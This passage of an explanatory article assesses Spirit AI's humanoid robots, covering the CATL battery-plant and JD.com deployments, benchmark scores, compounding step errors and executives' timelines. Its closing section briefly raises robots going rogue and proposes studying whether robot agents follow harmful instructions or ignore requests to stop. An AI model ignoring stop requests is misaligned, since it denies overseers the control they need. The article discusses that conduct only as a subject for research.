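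When the system paired models at random, the ranking needed roughly 1,000 comparisons to reach about 90% agreement with the final one. Choosing the most informative pairs cut this to between 400 and 500. A new model's rank in its first few days on such a leaderboard is therefore weak evidence that it is the best.

Developers can also learn a lot by giving a model to outside teams. In the November contest that Zhidongxi covered, 15 teams had 48 hours to adapt the same open model, LingBot-VLA 2.0, to three tasks on a Cobot Magic, the two-armed robot used in Table30. The organiser, a robotics company in China's Ant Group, supplied 647 demonstrations, but some of the fruit and vegetables in the test didn't appear in them. One team recorded more than a hundred extra demonstrations but didn't beat its first-round result, because the new recordings didn't match the test closely enough. Other teams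 used their time better by recording only the objects and movements that had caused failures.

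## How do Spirit AI's robots perform in factories, shops and homes?

Spirit AI's robots work in a battery factory and in shops, and the company has shown one tidying a living room. The only success rate reported from a customer's site is above 99%, the customer's figure for plugging test connectors into battery packs. Reports of these deployments don't name Spirit v1.5 as the model controlling the robots.

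| | CATL battery plant | JD.com stores | Moz2 service robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | plug in high-voltage test connectors | make coffee, with remote operators | planned: stock shelves, deliver to hotel rooms, guide visitors |
| Number of robots | tens, counted together with JD.com | tens, counted together with CATL | not stated |
| Success rate | above 99% | not stated | not stated |
| Speed | similar to a skilled worker | not stated | not stated |
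| Who reported the results | CATL; Spirit AI repeated the success rate | no results reported | no results reported |
| Spirit model | a VLA, version not stated | not stated | not stated |

### Connecting battery packs at CATL

CATL, the world's largest maker of electric-vehicle batteries, announced in December 2025 that humanoid robots had started work at its plant in Luoyang, in central China. According to Yicai's *China's CATL Deploys Embodied Intelligent Robots at Luoyang Battery Plant*, they do the final functional test before a battery pack leaves the line. The robots connect high-voltage test plugs to set positions on the pack. Workers used to do this by hand, which Pandaily's *World's First* describes as risky and uneven in efficiency.

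The robot is Spirit AI's Moz, which CATL calls Xiao Mo. Wiring is the difficult part of its job because a flexible cable never hangs in quite the same way twice. According to a CATL statement quoted in CleanTechnica's *Humanoid Robot Battery Production* (2025), the robot adjusts its force as it inserts and removes the cables. It also checks the connections, reports faults and carries out inspections between jobs.

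CATL reported that Moz worked as efficiently as a skilled person and handled nearly three times as much work per day. VnExpress' *World's largest EV battery maker CATL rolls out humanoid robots* attributes the extra work to running around the clock. This is consistent with a robot working at human speed for 24 hours, which would do three times as much as a person on an eight-hour shift. A plant that already ran three shifts would therefore need fewer people at this station but would not test more packs.

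These claims come from CATL, which has ties to Spirit AI. Gasgoo's *CATL brings humanoid robots onto battery lines in scale manufacturing* cites a press release on CATL's WeChat account. Caixin Global's *CATL Tests Humanoid Robots on Battery Production Lines* (2025) calls Spirit AI an affiliated startup, and Yicai reports that CATL's founder backs it. CATL also supplies the robots' batteries.

CATL announced a deployment "at scale", but Caixin Global described the project as a test and "a cautious push into industrial robotics". Nine months later, Spirit AI had only tens of Moz1 robots at CATL and JD.com combined, according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne.

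ChinaVenture's *宁王严选，银河通用* (2026), a June article full of praise for the rival robot maker Galbot, disputes even that. It describes Galbot as the only company of its kind to have passed CATL's acceptance inspection and the only one with robots working routinely on CATL's lines, where it had nearly 100. CATL announced a global partnership with Galbot that same week, according to Monika's *CATL, Galbot partner to scale embodied AI robots for industrial deployment* (2026).

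Galbot and Spirit AI could both have robots at CATL, because the jobs are different. *首款搭载宁德时代电池的人形机器人上岗* (2026), from the news site ifeng, reports that Galbot's machine moves and picks materials and can lift 50 kg with its two arms. Spirit AI's robots may have been working on the line without passing a formal acceptance inspection, which would also fit Caixin Global's description of a test. CATL has invested 1.1 billion yuan in Galbot, so it has a financial interest in good news about either supplier.

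CATL's announcement came more than three weeks before Spirit AI released v1.5. The factory robots may have used an earlier model or an unreleased version of v1.5, and Spirit AI may have since replaced whichever model they used.

### How a production line differs from Table30

The 99% at CATL and the 50.33% on Table30 measure very different things. Table30 covers 30 different tasks, while the CATL robots repeat one task with the same kind of pack at the same station. Engineers can keep improving the cameras, fixtures and model until that task works.

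Spirit v1.5 failed all ten attempts at the closest Table30 task, plugging in a network cable. This doesn't contradict CATL's figure, because the robot, the plug and probably the model were different. But it means nobody should expect the published model to reach 99% on a new plugging task.

A robot also has to be far more reliable in a factory than on a benchmark. At a station that makes 1,000 connections a day, a 50% success rate would mean 500 failures, and a person would do the job better. A 99% rate would still mean ten failures a day, each of which could hold up a pack. "Above 99%" also covers a wide range, from nine failures a day at 99.1% to one every ten days at 99.99%.

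CATL's figure may include second tries. If a robot succeeds 90% of the time, notices each failure and tries once more with the same chance of success, it will connect 99% of the plugs. That could be good enough for the factory if the second try is quick and the first does no damage, but the robot would fail on its first try much more often than the figure suggests.

A short test can't establish a success rate this high. A robot would need about 300 successes in a row to establish with 95% confidence a true rate of at least 99%, and that is as many attempts as a model makes on all of Table30. A busy production line could make that many connections in a day, so CATL could easily publish the number of connections and failures behind its claim.

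### Why small errors add up

Many useful jobs have several steps, and one failure can spoil the result. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, failures are independent and the robot never corrects an error, the chance of finishing *n* steps is

*P* = *p*ⁿ

A robot that succeeds at each step 90% of the time finishes a ten-step job about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Raising the success rate per step to 99% raises the completion rate to about 90%.

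| Success per step | Ten-step job finished | Twenty-step job finished |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% |

A robot needs about 99.9% reliability on each step to finish a ten-step job 99% of the time. This is one reason companies start with short jobs such as connecting a plug. Preparing a drink or clearing a kitchen involves many more chances to fail.

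Real robots can finish more jobs than the formula predicts if they recover from some of their mistakes or if their failures cluster. For example, if poor lighting causes most failures, a robot might fail several steps in one attempt and none in the next. But a sloppy grasp may count as a success and still make the next step harder.

### Coffee at JD.com

JD.com, a retailer and Spirit AI shareholder, uses Moz robots to make coffee and give demonstrations in its JD MALL stores. The two companies have an agreement that runs from 2026 to 2029, according to Gasgoo's *Spirit AI, JD Group Form Strategic Partnership*.

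People can remotely control these robots to pick up cups, grind beans and make espresso. The robots record camera images, joint movements and forces, which Spirit AI uses to train its models. Gasgoo doesn't report how often the robots work without a remote operator.

For now, the stores may be more useful to Spirit AI for collecting training data than for proving that its robots can run a coffee bar. Hangzhou.com.cn's *从“机器人会干活”到进厂上岗，这家企业加速跑进制造业* (2026) likewise describes the JD.com project as validation on real robots. The partners also want to try using robots to sort and dispense medicines in JD.com's pharmacies. Mistakes with medicines would be much more serious than a badly made coffee, so the robots' reliability would need to be tested separately in pharmacies.

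Hangzhou.com.cn also reports partnerships with the industrial suppliers Bosch China and Schaeffler, but gives no performance figures for either. CATL and JD.com have ties to Spirit AI, so they may be more patient with an unfinished product than other customers. A repeat order from a manufacturer with no ties to Spirit AI would be better evidence that the robots save money.

### Moz2 and the living-room demonstration

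Spirit AI first showed Moz2, a robot meant for supermarkets, hotels and office buildings, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026. It has a wheeled base, folding legs and three-fingered hands, with 32 degrees of freedom (independent ways its parts can move). According to Gasgoo's *WAIC 2026* (2026), operators can attach a delivery tray or change the robot's exterior to match a brand.

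Moz2 isn't yet doing these jobs. Spirit AI is first using it to study how people interact with a robot in commercial settings. Han Fengtao, the chief executive, told the Securities Times that people's acceptance is the first hurdle for a service robot, ahead of precision. The company plans to gradually transfer Moz1's skills to Moz2.

That transfer may be difficult, because a movement that works with one hand may fail with another. Spirit AI designed Moz2 and its uDAS recording devices together so that human demonstrations would suit the robot's body. This should help with new recordings, but Gasgoo gives no test results for Moz2.

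At the same event, a Moz1 running Spirit v1.6 received a single instruction to tidy the living room. It put a cola in the fridge and a dirty bowl in the dishwasher while a screen displayed its plan. When a child threw a ball of tissue on the floor, the robot stopped, put it in the bin and went back to its task. Han said v1.6 combines a VLA with a world model, which predicts what will happen if the robot takes a given action.

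This demonstration was harder than repeating one movement because the robot had to change its plan. But a few successes at an exhibition don't show how often it would succeed in an ordinary home. Spirit AI also entered the second World Humanoid Robot Games, where its robots worked autonomously and came first in the office event and second in catering. The office event included setting out meeting supplies, printing documents and disposing of waste paper. Hangzhou.com.cn reports the rankings but not the success rates, so it's unclear how many mistakes the robots made.

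### What Gao expects

Gao Yang, the chief scientist, was more cautious about the robots' abilities when he spoke to Reuters in September 2026. He said they succeeded 90% of the time at simple tasks in structured living rooms, but still had trouble with new tasks and with fine movements such as unscrewing a bottle cap. Reuters didn't name the model or give the number of attempts.

If the 90% applies to each object the robot puts away, it would tidy ten objects without a failure only about a third of the time. A failure might be acceptable if the robot left one sock on the floor, but not if it dropped a glass. Performance also falls in unfamiliar situations, where Spirit AI's later model, Spirit v1.8, succeeded in 40.4% of attempts in the company's own tests.

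Gao expects robots to reach what he calls the GPT-3.0 milestone, named after the language model OpenAI released in 2020, by mid-2027. Reuters summarised this as robots completing most general-purpose tasks from spoken instructions, but Gao's own wording was weaker. He said a robot would carry out "a series of reasonable physical actions to attempt the task", which would include reaching for the right bottle and failing to open it.

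He expects the first industrial uses over the next one to two years and simpler jobs in commercial services about two years from now. He said homes are far harder and gave no date for them. The order makes sense because a factory can keep a robot's surroundings fixed, while kitchens differ in their cupboards, lighting and clutter.

Han similarly told TMTPost that large-scale use would probably begin between late 2027 and 2028, and that sales would grow quickly only once models succeeded at 70% to 80% of tasks without task-specific training. Spirit v1.8's 40.4% is well short of that, even though the company had fine-tuned it on data from the same type of robot.

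Han also wants to sell at least 100,000 robots a year before the largest technology companies fully enter the market. Spirit AI was still far from that goal in September, with tens of robots at its two main sites. In July, TMTPost judged that the company's large-scale deployment was still at the very earliest stage. Its rival Unitree shipped more than 5,500 robots in 2025, but shipments can overstate progress. ChinaVenture estimated that about 80% of the humanoids shipped that year went to laboratories, commercial performances and similar uses.

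### Force limits and alignment

Gao told Reuters that Spirit AI's robots have force control throughout the body. If a robot meets too much resistance, it brakes automatically. A robot whose arm presses against a person should therefore stop instead of pushing harder. Moz1 also has wheels, so it is less likely than a walking robot to fall over in an emergency stop.

However, a force limit works only after contact. A knife can cut someone with little force, and a robot can spill boiling water on someone without touching them. The limit also has to be high enough for useful work, such as pushing in a stiff connector. Robots in homes and shops will need further safeguards, such as keeping a safe distance from people and refusing dangerous instructions.

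Reuters also asked about the risk of AI systems going rogue, after hacking incidents had led US AI companies to call for slower development. Gao considered this risk less pressing for robots because their models are still too immature. He said research on advanced safety and alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) would become "much more actionable" once robot models reached a mature, autonomous "GPT-4.0" stage, but he didn't say when that would be.

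Gao has a point, since researchers can learn little about a robot's long-term goals while it struggles to open a bottle. But researchers could already control robots with general-purpose AI agents instead of immature models, and study whether the robots follow harmful instructions or ignore requests to stop. These agents roughly matched specialised VLAs in the RoboColosseum tests.
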